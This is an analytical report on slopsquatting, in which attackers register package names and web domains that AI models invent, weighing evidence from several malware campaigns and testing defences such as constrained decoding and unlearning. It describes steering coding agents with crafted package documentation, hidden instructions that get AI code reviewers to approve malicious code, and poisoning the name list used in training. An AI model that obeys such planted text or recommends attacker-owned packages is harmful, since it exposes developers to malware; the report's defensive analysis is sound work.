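Unit 42 believes that its own system and the attacker in the marketplace case arrived at the domain by "the same mechanism", a model's prediction of the brand's address. The phishing kit contained the project folder of an AI coding assistant, and the session logs show that the attacker used the assistant to copy the shop's pages, write the server code and build a Telegram channel for the stolen data. But the logs, as Unit 42 describes them, don't show how the attacker chose the domain.

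A simpler explanation is that phishers and models both pick obvious names. Phishers have long joined a brand name to an ordinary word such as "login" or "app", because the result looks official and is usually available. Models have learned from text containing many real addresses built the same way. The watchlist has about 270 domains for each of the 913 brands, so phishers would likely register at least one of them by chance.

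Suppose phishers register 3,000 new domains a month that join one of these brands to an ordinary word, and the watchlist happens to contain 1 per cent of the names they choose. Unit 42 would then see about 30 matches a month even if no phisher had ever queried a model. The real numbers are unknown, since Unit 42 doesn't say how many of its 250,000 domains were registered or how many of those registrations were harmless.

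The UAE bank's domain is the clearest sign that an attacker can choose the same name as a model without querying one. An attacker registered it on 1 April 2025 and had been using it for nearly a year when Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 takes this to confirm that the name was "structurally inevitable", but an attacker doesn't need a model to find a name that obvious. The attacker could have queried an older model, though nothing in the case suggests this.

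The same case also undermines Unit 42's argument that the models can't have learned the malicious domains in training because both models came out before anyone registered them. The UAE domain is older than the model released in June 2025, and possibly older than the one released that April. Training data usually ends some months before release, so memorisation is still unlikely, but the release dates don't rule it out. The European bank's domain also had a previous owner, so a person had thought of that name first.

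Two other details of the marketplace case fit poorly with an attack on people who follow a model's advice. The fake site was aimed at customers, but Unit 42 prints three of the questions that led to the domain, and only one, about updating a payment method, might come from a customer. The other two, about a test environment for payments and an administrative dashboard, are ones a merchant or developer might ask. The models also gave addresses on subdomains, while the kit files that Unit 42 lists were on the main domain. An attacker who had collected these answers would probably have put something at those exact addresses.

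One of the betting domains fits the simpler explanation less well. Its suffix, "es", normally suggests Spain or Spanish, though the site was in Bengali and took bets in Bangladeshi taka. But the same person registered it within 18 minutes of the other betting domain, so they may just have been working through a list of brands and suffixes.

A better test would need a second watchlist. For each domain that the models gave, researchers could pick another unregistered domain that combines the same brand with a word the models did not use. The two words would have to be about equally popular with phishers, judged, for example, by how often each appears in phishing domains from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If phishers registered the models' domains several times as often as the others, this would suggest that they were getting names from models. The evidence would be stronger if they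 mostly registered the names that models repeat most, or if they began to register a name only after the release of a model that gives it.

Even this test could not show what the attackers intended. A phisher who asks a chatbot to suggest a domain for a fake shop will tend to get the names the model produces most often, and may never think about the people who ask the same model for the real shop. The phisher would then have got the name from a model without probing it for answers that other users receive. To distinguish this from deliberate targeting, investigators would need the attacker's own conversations with the model or a site built to receive the model's users.

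### PhantomRaven and unused-imports

PhantomRaven, which included the npm package unused-imports, is the campaign most often cited as large-scale slopsquatting. Koi Security counted more than 86,000 downloads of the campaign's 126 packages. The packages contained only a harmless greeting, but each listed a dependency by web address instead of registry name, so npm fetched that dependency from the attacker's server during installation and ran its script.

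The npm package unused-imports often appears as a separate example, so readers can easily count one campaign twice. *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), its entry in OSV's public database of software flaws and malware, warns owners to treat any computer that had the package as fully compromised.

Koi Security says that victims installed the packages on the advice of AI assistants. Its evidence is other people's software that depended on the packages. This shows that developers used them, but not where they got the names, and the company doesn't show any AI model's answer that contains one of those names. The download count isn't good evidence either, because automatic downloads could account for thousands of downloads. At the 60 to 100 per release that Aikido Security observed, 126 packages with one release each would collect about 7,600 to 12,600 downloads with no users.

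Attackers could have come up with many of the names without using a model. Koi Security's three examples are all real plugin names for the JavaScript tools ESLint and Babel with the prefix removed. These tools let developers leave out the prefix in settings files, so a person may well assume that the short name is also the package's name. An attacker could produce such names by deleting the prefixes from a list of popular plugins. Models could also mistake the short name for the package's name, which is why the names look like ones a model invented.

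Later packages also fit this explanation. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, a report for the security company Endor Labs, Misal and Raj (2026) describe 88 more that appeared between November 2025 and February 2026. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they say the attacker bet that developers would leave out a prefix, and worked through one popular family of packages after another.

Other names look like attempts at dependency confusion, which targets companies' internal packages. Koi Security's list includes names that refer to GitLab, Airbnb and Microsoft's commerce software, and Misal and Raj found two that imitate another company's private packages. An attacker would not need a model to find such names.

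How much harm the campaign did is also unclear. Koi Security describes it as stealing passwords and access tokens. Misal and Raj found that the code collected e-mail addresses, computer details and information about companies' software build systems, but apparently sent out no secrets or credentials. The code was almost identical in all four waves, with 257 of its 259 lines unchanged, so their finding should also apply to the packages Koi Security described.

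Misal and Raj attribute all four waves to the same operator. In March 2026, the author of the 88 newer packages contacted them and denied malicious intent. The author said the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support reports for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who find flaws. By then, the server for the second wave was delivering a harmless script.

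Misal and Raj softened their report but still criticise the methods. The packages collected far more data than a test needs and included no notice to users about any research. The operator also used more than 50 throwaway accounts and could have changed the code on the server at any time. Misal and Raj therefore had stronger reasons to suspect an attack than a registration alone would give. The operator's explanation may be self-serving, but it is plausible because bug bounty hunters do look for dependency confusion.

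PhantomRaven therefore supports the second claim only in part, because the code took people's data without their consent but probably didn't take their passwords. On the first claim, the names were certainly registered, but neither company shows that a model had invented them. There is no evidence for the third claim.

### Names from a script, and a near miss

In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* gave another large campaign the same label. It describes packages that install software for controlling a victim's computer, most of them published within 48 hours. The harm is much clearer than in PhantomRaven's case. Despite its title, the report says only that the names appear to be AI inventions "or randomly generated".

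The second possibility is more likely. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) identifies 846 components in the same campaign and describes how the attacker generated accounts and published a few packages from each. Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype Identifies 846-Package npm Campaign Using Automated Account Creation* reports that the attacker named the packages by automatically recombining pieces of real package names. A script can produce hundreds of such names in a moment. The campaign supports the part of the second claim about harm, but no published evidence connects its names to a model's answers.

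Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, retells the story of an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose coding agent suggested a package. The engineer looked it up before installing it and found a code repository only a few days old with almost no downloads. According to Churchill, the model had invented the name and an attacker had filled the package with malware. This is a much smaller case, but it would be stronger evidence if someone could confirm it.

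If the package was only a few days old, the model can't have learned about it in training. It must have invented the name or found the package through a search. If it invented the name, the account would support both of the first two claims and be rare evidence of a model passing a malicious package to a real user. But the account is second-hand, and a new repository with few downloads is suspicious but not necessarily malicious.

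### PromptMink

The security company ReversingLabs describes a different way of exploiting coding agents. In the campaign it calls PromptMink, attackers published packages that do useful work with cryptocurrencies and come with detailed, enthusiastic documentation. These packages contain no malware, but they depend on others that steal secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the attackers replaced it and kept the trusted package in place. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months, and attributes them to the North Korean group Famous Chollima.

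The company found two cases in which AI agents seem to have been deceived by the packages. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that one of the packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. In February, someone added the same package to an automated trading program, in a code change that listed Claude Opus as co-author. That label shows Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or the human developer chose the package.

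In PromptMink, the attackers chose the package names themselves, without needing a model to invent them, and tried to make their packages look like the best answer to a developer's request. This is closer to the study by Liu and colleagues, who steered an agent towards a chosen package, than to slopsquatting. PromptMink therefore doesn't support the first claim, although the malware and the two cases show a real danger to people who rely on agents.

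On the third claim, ReversingLabs points out that attackers can test a lure on a model before they publish it, which they can't easily do with human victims. Such a test would be probing in the broad sense, because the attacker would ask the model which package it recommends, rewrite the documentation and ask again. But ReversingLabs describes only what attackers can do, and reports no prompts or test runs that show them doing it.

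It is also uncertain whether the attackers aimed the documentation at agents. ReversingLabs infers that they did from its boastful tone and the two cases. But the attackers used AI to write much of their material, and one file still contained a model-generated question about whether to obfuscate the documentation too, so the tone may simply have come from the model. ReversingLabs also says that the packages fooled agents more successfully than people, but two cases involving agents, with no count of human victims, can't establish that.

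### Amazon's remark about probing

The most direct public statement about the third claim comes from Amazon. In the AWS post *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, Amazon says that attackers are beginning to "probe AI-based code systems". MeriTalk dates the announcement to 29 July 2026. Amazon amended the post on 11 August to clarify a different point, which may be why people sometimes date the remark to August.

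The remark is in the introduction, and the rest of the post gives no case to support it. Amazon later calls slopsquatting an "emerging technique" but describes it only in general terms, without naming an invented package, model or attacker, or giving a count. It then discusses hidden instructions that could get an AI reviewer to approve malicious code, a technique it expects to become more common. The word "probe" could refer to either technique, or just mean that attackers are trying things out.

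Amazon can see a lot of malicious activity and may have unpublished evidence. Its remark is a reason to take the third claim seriously, but outsiders can't check it.

The attacks that gave the post its title are well documented, but they did not involve invented names. Amazon attributes them with medium confidence to a North Korean group. The attackers tricked the maintainers of the popular npm packages axios, debug and chalk into giving them access, then published malicious updates. They also planted a malicious file in a fourth package.

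These attacks also suggest why criminals might not bother with slopsquatting. Developers download axios more than 100 million times a week, and the malicious versions of debug and chalk affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. An attacker who registers an invented name has to wait for a model to suggest it and for someone to install it. But slopsquatting may still appeal to attackers who couldn't deceive a popular package's maintainer to take it over, because registering a name is free and takes no skill.

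## Tests of defences that check or correct names

Developers and registries can try to suppress invented package names, although nobody knows how often criminals exploit them. Researchers have tested defences at several points between a model writing a name and a computer installing the package. Most of these defences rely on a registry's list of real names, so they are weakest once an attacker has registered an invented one.

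### Restricting the model to real names

Because a registry has a complete list of its packages, software can rule out invented names while the model is still writing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, built a tool that does this for Python:

1. A parser follows the model's output and waits for an install command in a block of code. It leaves all other text alone.
2. When a package name begins, the tool consults PyPI's 706,618 names. It has compiled them into an automaton, a map of which letters can follow each possible beginning of a name.
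3. Before each token, the tool works out which tokens would keep the text on the way to a listed name. It allows a space or a line break only if the name so far is complete.
4. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero.

If the registry contained only numpy, numba and pandas, a model that had written "num" could finish only with numpy or numba.

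Liu and colleagues tested the tool on five open-weight models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the tool, the models invented between 3.3 and 8.4 per cent of the packages they recommended, and with it they invented none. This result follows from the design, because the researchers checked the names against the same list that the tool enforces. A listed name can still be the wrong one, because when a model starts to write an invented name, the tool forces it to complete a real name with the same beginning. The study didn't check whether those packages do what the user wants.

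Answers took 7 to 28 per cent longer with the tool. The paper reports that this added no more than 0.3 seconds, but its timings show almost 0.6 seconds for one model. Building the automaton takes more than four seconds, so the tool builds it once and then reloads it in under a tenth of a second.

The models' HumanEval scores did not change. This is limited evidence that the tool preserves coding ability, since HumanEval tests short functions rather than install commands, and the tool rarely intervenes. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse. In a 2024 study, Spracklen's team trained models on answers without invented names. For one DeepSeek model, this cut the rate of invented names from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the HumanEval score fell from 72.6 to 45.7 per cent.

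PackMonitor covers only "pip install" commands in chat answers. It does not cover the separate files where developers often list packages, or import statements, where someone may see an unfamiliar name and try to install it. The tool also needs the model's token scores, so only the company that runs the model, or someone who runs an open-weight model, can add it.

### Training invented names out

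Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, change the model itself. Their method, adaptive unlearning, works in a loop:

1. The model answers programming questions that tend to draw out invented names. A program looks up each package in a copy of PyPI's list.
2. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. It keeps the remaining text close to what the model wrote before, because an early version without this step badly damaged the model's coding.
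3. The model trains on the same answers many times before it writes new ones. With a single pass, 13.8 per cent of its package names were still invented, compared with 4 per cent after 14 passes.
4. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

The penalty for an invented name is log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability that the model now gives the name divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls the strength of the effect. As r approaches zero, so does the penalty, and training stops lowering the name's probability. Simply training against the invented names has no such limit and can ruin a model if it goes on too long.

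The method cut the rate of invented names from 21.2 to 2.6 per cent in a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters, and the model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0 to 68.6. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.8 to 6.1 per cent, but the coding score also fell, from 77.4 to 73.2. Training directly against the invented names reduced the larger model's rate only to 13.8 per cent but left its coding score almost unchanged. A developer may therefore have to choose between fewer invented names and better code.

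Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 Python questions that they chose because the models invented many names when answering them. They tested on 40 questions, two rewordings of each original, so the results show that the effect holds for new wording but not that it holds for new tasks.

The training also changed more than package names. The authors used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed, to measure the shift in the smaller model's answers. It was 0.08 for code, 1.42 for questions about packages and 0.99 for general instructions. The paper's subtitle calls the method "surgical", which fits the result for code but not for general instructions.

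A real name isn't always useful. In the paper's main example, training made the model almost certain to recommend wsgiref, which nobody needs to install because Python's standard library already includes it.

### Asking a model to check the names

Users can ask a model to check its own answer, even though they can't change its training or its token scores. Li and Gao (2025) tested a three-step version of this check, called chain-of-confirmation, in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*. The model lists the packages in its code, answers yes or no when asked whether each one exists, and then rewrites the code using only the packages it has confirmed.

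Li and Gao tested the check with GPT-4o-mini on 20,721 programming questions. The original answers contained 1,925 package names, of which 146 (7.6 per cent) were invented. After the check, the answers contained 1,569 names, of which 57 (3.6 per cent) were invented, but the model had also dropped about 15 per cent of the real packages. Simpler instructions left a higher share of invented names and removed more real packages. When Li and Gao told the model not to recommend packages that don't exist, 6.4 per cent of the names were still invented and 26 per cent of the real packages disappeared. When they told it to avoid recommending packages at all, 5.7 per cent of the names it still gave were invented and 57 per cent of the real packages disappeared.

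The model checks names only from memory. This can still help, because a model that invents a package during a task may correctly answer a direct question about it afterwards. But small models gained less from checking themselves in the PackMonitor study, where one DeepSeek model's rate fell only from 8.4 to 7.6 per cent. CodeLlama's rate fell from 6.3 to 1.3 per cent when it also received a list of relevant real packages, but it then recommended 231 packages instead of 1,004.

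Asking a second model helps little if it is closely related to the first. When Llama 3.1 8B kept producing suspicious names, Raj and Sahu passed the request to a larger Llama model, which gave an acceptable answer in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same names. A model from another company might do better, but Raj and Sahu didn't test one.

### Looking the name up first

A coding tool with web access can search for the real project instead of relying on memory. Spira and colleagues compared 1,381 runs of Cursor CLI, covering three models and five recent GitHub projects. The tool gave the right address 93.4 per cent of the time when it searched first and 0.9 per cent of the time when it didn't. It skipped the search in 32 per cent of runs.

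They therefore propose building the search into the function that fetches files, so that the model can't skip it. The 93.4 per cent figure comes from runs in which the model chose to search, so a forced search might do somewhat better or worse.

Searching also fails when several projects have the same name. For one of the five projects, Gemini 3 Flash searched in every run and was still wrong in 55 per cent of them. On ClawHub, the marketplace for assistants' skills, three skills with Chinese documentation didn't appear among the top ten results for an English request, so a search there would not have corrected the assistant's mistake.

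### Judging packages that exist

Checking that a package exists before installing it, as is usually advised, can still lead a user to install the wrong one, even when no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up four names from Raj and Sahu's study and found a package on PyPI under each. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The tabula package on PyPI dates from 2012 and formats plain-text tables, while the PDF tool is called tabula-py.

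Checking names against package registries can also reject a correct name. Schipper reviewed the install commands that his own coding agents proposed in August 2026 and found 34 different package names. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a private package of his own, so none of the names were invented. The sample is far too small to show how often agents invent names, but it is a rare record of ordinary use.

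Raj and Sahu's tool also assesses packages that exist. If PyPI has no package under a name, the tool checks a short table of import names before rejecting the name. If a package exists, a classifier uses ten features, such as the name's length, its similarity to popular names and whether the package's page links to GitHub.

By the tool's own standard, 228 of 300 requests (76 per cent) ended with acceptable code, including those that needed retries or the larger model. The other 72 would produce a warning. Two features, the number of listed maintainers and the link to GitHub, provided 82 per cent of the classifier's signal. A rule using only these two did as well as the classifier, which used 400 decision trees.

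Both features have problems. Raj and Sahu report that PyPI's public data usually shows no maintainers even for genuine projects, which may cause false alarms about small ones. New packages also look suspicious for months. Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against an attacker who gives a package convincing details, so its ability to spot neglected packages may not carry over to stopping an attack.

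A defence that checks only package names also misses other kinds of names that models invent. Li and Gao asked four models for configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. Between 70 and 96 per cent of the add-ons in those files did not exist. Li and Gao propose a browser extension that would check packages, web domains and GitHub accounts and warn the user, but they report no test of it.

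### What registries do

Registries can stop an attacker from getting the name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. These rules left 41 of the Python names on Churilov's earlier list open to outsiders. The rules don't explain why all the others were unavailable, since some turned out to belong to real packages. npm reserves names under certain prefixes for the organisations that own them, and often replaces malware with a harmless holding package.

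GitHub's rules did not stop Spira and colleagues from registering an unused account name and giving their repository the name of a popular project. The researchers suggest that GitHub could allow only one repository with each name across all accounts. This would be hard to introduce because developers routinely copy projects into their own accounts under the same name. The researchers also suggest that platforms register likely wrong addresses themselves and redirect users to the real project.

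PyPI also relies on users to report problems. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) explains why the site stopped accepting new accounts from one e-mail provider after a mass upload of projects. PyPI's administrators first heard of the problem from a user after Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist. PyPI advises users to verify project names and not to copy them from an AI model.

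### Placeholders, review and delays

Volunteers can also register invented names before attackers do. In a forum thread called *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a Python developer announced that he and a friend had done this for many names beginning with "mcp", a common prefix for tools that connect to AI models. Several replies were critical. Someone who had tried the same thing said that it broke PyPI's rules and that the two should instead ask its administrators to prohibit the names. Another person pointed out that genuine projects would now need the volunteers' permission to use the names, and that an attacker might persuade the volunteers to hand one over.

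Prohibiting a name in the registry also keeps it off the list of real packages, so PackMonitor and adaptive unlearning still work. A placeholder would put the name on that list, so PackMonitor would allow it and adaptive unlearning would teach the model to recommend it.

According to Churilov, neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. The *Python Developer Tooling Handbook* explains why reviewing them would be difficult. PyPI gained 130,000 new projects in 2025, and only one engineer works full time on its safety and security. At ten minutes per project, reviewing them all would take almost 22,000 hours, or about a dozen people working full time. That doesn't include new versions of existing projects, where an attacker could add malware after passing the first review. Reviewing only projects whose names AI models are known to invent would be far easier, since few of those names are registered.

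Users can also set some installers, such as pnpm for JavaScript and uv for Python, to ignore releases newer than a chosen date or age. None of the studies above tested this. A delay of a week would probably have blocked the package that the Softjourn engineer found, because its repository was only a few days old. But a delay helps only if someone detects the malware before the delay ends. When attackers hijack a popular package, someone is likely to notice quickly because many people install the bad version. A package under an invented name may have hardly any users, so its owner may be able to wait out the delay without anyone noticing the malware.

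### Before and after an attacker registers the name

An existence check works best while a name is unregistered, when there is nothing harmful to install, and fails once an attacker has registered it. Suppressing unregistered names is still useful because people copy model-written commands into instructions and projects, where an attacker can exploit them later. It also leaves fewer names for an attacker to find by probing the model.

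The table shows what each defence does at the two stages. The entries for after registration are mostly inferences from how the defences work, because few tests included a hostile package.

| Defence | Name still unregistered | Attacker has registered the name | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | Blocks it in install commands | Allows it after the next list update | Five small models from 2023 and 2024 |
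| Adaptive unlearning | Makes it much less likely | Keeps it unlikely if training came first, promotes it if registration did | Two DeepSeek models, 7 and 16 billion parameters |
| Chain-of-confirmation | Roughly halves the rate | Works as before until a newer model learns the name | GPT-4o-mini |
| Search before fetching | Usually finds the real project | Helps if the real project still ranks first | Three models from 2025, in Cursor CLI |
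| Raj and Sahu's classifier | Not needed, as the existence check catches it | Flags it if the package looks neglected | Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama as fallback |
| Prohibited name or placeholder | Keeps it from attackers | Comes too late, unless the registry removes the package | Does not depend on the model |
| Installation delay | Has no effect | Gives others time to find the malware | Does not depend on the model |

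None of these tests used a model released in 2026. PackMonitor's method should also work on larger models, because it doesn't depend on information stored in the model. It is less clear whether adaptive unlearning would, because the larger of the two models it was tested on lost some coding ability. Spracklen and colleagues could not afford to try it on a frontier model.

The authors call the main weakness of this training method "oracle poisoning". The oracle is the list the training program uses to check which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before training begins, the program finds it on the list and labels it valid. Training then makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. The authors describe this as a limitation but did not test it. They recommend training only with a copy of the list that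 someone has checked for such packages.

Churilov found that about 1 per cent of invented names gained an owner within six months, which suggests that the list would contain few such errors. But an attacker needs only one name that the model often repeats.

PackMonitor relies on the same kind of list, but an attacker who gets a name onto it does less harm. PackMonitor then stops blocking the name, without making the model more likely to choose it. After the registry removes the package, PackMonitor blocks the name again at its next update. A model that has learned to recommend the name would keep doing so until someone retrained it.

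An older copy of the list would leave out attackers' recent packages, but also recent legitimate ones. PyPI gains between 8,000 and 24,000 projects a month, so a six-month-old list would lack roughly 50,000 to 140,000 projects. PackMonitor would then not name the missing legitimate packages, and adaptive unlearning would train the model to avoid them.

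## Whether more varied answers would protect users

An attacker who probes a model relies on other users getting the same answers, so probing would presumably be less useful if the answers varied more. Theories about security patrols and shared software support this idea, but their assumptions fit passwords much better than package names or web addresses.

### Patrols that an attacker can watch

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender with too few guards to cover every target and an attacker who watches before striking. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, analyse a general version. The defender decides how often to guard each target. The attacker learns these frequencies and picks the target with the highest expected payoff. If the defender guards a target with probability c, that payoff is

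c × (payoff if guarded) + (1 − c) × (payoff if unguarded)

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol. An attacker gains 3 by hitting the large terminal when it is unguarded, 1 by hitting the small one when it is unguarded, and nothing by hitting a guarded terminal. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol always guards the large terminal, an attacker who has noticed this will hit the small one and gain 1. If the patrol instead picks a terminal at random each day, with a three-quarters chance of picking the large one, the attacker can expect only 0.75 from either. No other schedule lowers the attacker's best expected gain further. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on games like this one to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used it to choose flights.

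This approach requires an attacker who watches, and *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) notes that the attacker must be able to observe the defender's actions over time before striking. But many attackers do little surveillance, according to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016). Even one who watches learns only how often the guard is in each place, not where the guard will be on a given day. The basic model also assumes that the attacker strikes one target. Korzhyk and colleagues find that many of their results no longer hold when the attacker can strike several at once.

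The assumption that an attacker can learn the odds but not the next choice fits public AI models well. Anyone can measure how often a model gives a certain answer, but an outsider can't see which answer a particular user will get. The assumption that an attacker picks a single target fits badly, because an attacker can register twenty package names almost as easily as one. There is also an unstated requirement that every random choice be acceptable to the defender. This holds for scheduled patrols but not for web addresses, because a wrong address is of no use to the person who asked for it.

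### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is a well-known argument against software monoculture, in which nearly everyone runs the same program. It focused on Microsoft, whose Windows accounted for 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Owning more computers helps against such an attack only if they are of different kinds. The paper therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

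The report's argument for diversity assumes that one attack can reach every computer with the same flaw, that other systems have different flaws, and that the benefits of diversity outweigh its drawbacks. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, questioned parts of this argument seven years later in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. He also argued that diversity requires more expertise, and that one system secured by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff.

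A package name invented by a model is like a flaw shared by many computers, since an attacker who registers it once can reach everyone who receives the name. Diverse operating systems protect people from worms largely because a worm's author needs a new method of attack for each system, which takes skill and time. More varied answers would add very little work for a slopsquatter, who can upload the same package again under each new name.

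Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an attacker. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If the algorithm ranks three candidates A, C, B, although B is better than C, two firms that both use it will hire A and C, whereas a firm using its own ranking might have hired B.

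They prove that, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally choose although they would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with its own ranking. If both firms went back to private rankings, the one choosing second would have a less accurate rival and so find better candidates left over. The result needs two conditions:

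- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking is still better on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The firm that chooses second does better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate.

This model depends on competition for the same candidates. Customers do not compete for a bank's address, so the result gives no reason to vary it. The result could apply to advice about scarce things, such as which jobs to apply for, though the loss may be modest even there. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves the question open for some other models.

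### When only one answer is right

A model that always gives a bank's correct web address is predictable, but an attacker gains nothing from predicting that answer because the bank owns the domain. More varied answers could only replace the correct address with a wrong one, or one wrong address with another.

The second kind of change spreads the errors out, which may look useful. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model the same question, 4 per cent get a wrong name that an outsider could register, and all 4,000 of them act on the answer. The table compares a model that gives them all the same wrong name with one that spreads its errors evenly over twenty names. In both cases the attacker registers every wrong name.

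| | One wrong name | Twenty wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| People who get each name | 4,000 | 200 |
| People the attacker reaches if registration is free and safe | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| What each person must be worth to the attacker to cover a $10 fee per name | 0.25 cents | 5 cents |
| People reached on average if each name has a 10% chance of early detection, independently of the others | 3,600 | 3,600 |
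| The same, if detecting one name exposes them all | 3,600 | about 490 |

If registering a name carries no risk and is free, as it is on PyPI and npm, spreading the model's errors over more names protects nobody. A fee makes the attack less profitable, but the roughly ten dollars a domain costs is too little to matter much. If each person were worth 50 cents to the attacker, the model would have to spread its errors over more than 200 names before the fee made the attack unprofitable.

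The risk of detection protects users only if the package names are linked. An attacker who publishes all twenty packages from one account may lose them all when someone reports one. If each package has a 10 per cent chance of being detected early, the chance that none is detected early is only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). Attackers can weaken this link by using separate accounts, and the operator of PhantomRaven used more than 50.

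Spreading the errors across more names also makes probing more expensive, but not by much. An attacker who wants a 99 per cent chance of seeing every wrong name would need about 113 answers if there is one name and about 3,800 if there are twenty. Churilov estimates that a sweep about the size of that study, which collected nearly 200,000 answers, costs about $1,160, so 3,800 answers would cost about $22.

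Unit 42 argues that consistent errors also help defenders, who can list the domains that models invent and watch for new registrations. A registry can protect all 4,000 people by prohibiting one package name if all the errors use that name, but it has to find and prohibit twenty names if the errors are spread across twenty. Concentrated errors may therefore be better for users, provided that a defender gets to the name first.

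### What temperature does

Raising the temperature is the most obvious way to make a model's answers vary more. In the first section's example, going from 0.1 to 1.5 cut the chance of the most likely continuation from 99.9 to about 52 per cent. This lowers accuracy if that continuation is right. If it is wrong, the low setting is worse, because the model makes the same mistake almost every time.

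Published tests suggest that both situations are common. In Unit 42's study of web addresses, the share that did not resolve was lowest at the middle setting:

| Temperature | Addresses that did not resolve |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.6% |
| 0.7 | 32.5% |
| 1.5 | 43.1% |

Even at a temperature of 0.1, about a third of the addresses did not lead to any site. The domain that a phisher later used for the fake postal marketplace came up at all three settings, so a product set to a low temperature would not have avoided it. The share of addresses that threat databases had flagged as malicious stayed between 0.57 and 0.63 per cent.

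Unit 42 concludes that a high temperature considerably increases the danger from invented addresses. That may be true, but the company counted each different address only once. If a model makes as many errors at a temperature of 1.5 as at a lower one but spreads them over more addresses, the share of wrong addresses rises even though no more users are misled. The figures don't separate the effect of extra errors from that of more varied ones.

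The evidence on package names is mixed. In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, the rate of invented names for OpenAI's models rose sharply only above a temperature of 1. The open-weight models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at their highest settings they invented more packages than they named correctly. Zheng and colleagues expected a similar rise for Rust, but temperature made only a marginal difference when they compared four models at five settings from 0 to 2.

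Less randomness doesn't solve the problem either. When the eight small models tested by Djire and colleagues always chose the most likely token, they still invented 19.3 per cent of the packages they named, compared with 24.7 per cent under ordinary sampling. When Spracklen's team stopped models from using unlikely tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly. Many invented names are therefore the model's most likely answer rather than a result of random sampling, as the tests with repeated questions also suggest.

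A developer who wants fewer wrong names should avoid very high temperatures, but can't expect a low temperature to remove the names most useful to an attacker, because the names that remain are the ones a model repeats most reliably.

### When any unpredictable answer will do

The theory of random patrols fits passwords much better. Users don't care what their password is, as long as nobody can guess it. An attacker often gets only a few guesses before the account locks, much like an attacker who can strike only a few targets. The best defence is to make every possible password equally likely, so that no guess is better than any other.

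Raising the temperature cannot make a model's answers varied enough to protect users. Irregular ran its main password tests at 0.7, a common setting, and one password made up 36 per cent of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, the same password appeared twice in ten attempts. At 0, it appeared all ten times. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether 1.0 is any better than 0.7, but even a one-in-five chance of guessing a password on the first try would be useful to an attacker.

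A higher temperature limit would not help much, because the model favours some characters so strongly. In one 20-character password that Irregular examined, GPT-5.2 had given one of the characters a probability of 99.7 per cent. If that probability is for a temperature of 1, then at 2 the model would still choose the same character between 69 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on how the remaining 0.3 per cent is divided among the other 69 characters in Irregular's set. A temperature high enough to even out the characters would also turn the rest of the model's answer into nonsense.

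A cryptographically secure random generator, which password managers and operating systems already include, solves the problem of predictable passwords. Attackers can know exactly how the generator works and run it as often as they like without learning anything about another user's password. Secret keys for web applications also need to be generated this way.

To get agents to use the generator every time, Irregular recommends technical controls that prevent them from making up passwords or replace any they do make up. It regards written instructions to the agent as a weaker safeguard, which seems right, since changing one word of a request was enough to make some agents stop using the generator. It also recommends replacing any existing passwords that a model may have written.

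Some shared software already combines uniformity with randomness. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that a monoculture is a sensible defence when combined with automated diversity. In one common form of automated diversity, the operating system loads a program into a different part of memory each time it runs. An attacker who has studied one copy then doesn't know where to find things in another, but the program works the same way for everyone. As with passwords, the user has no reason to prefer one memory location over another.

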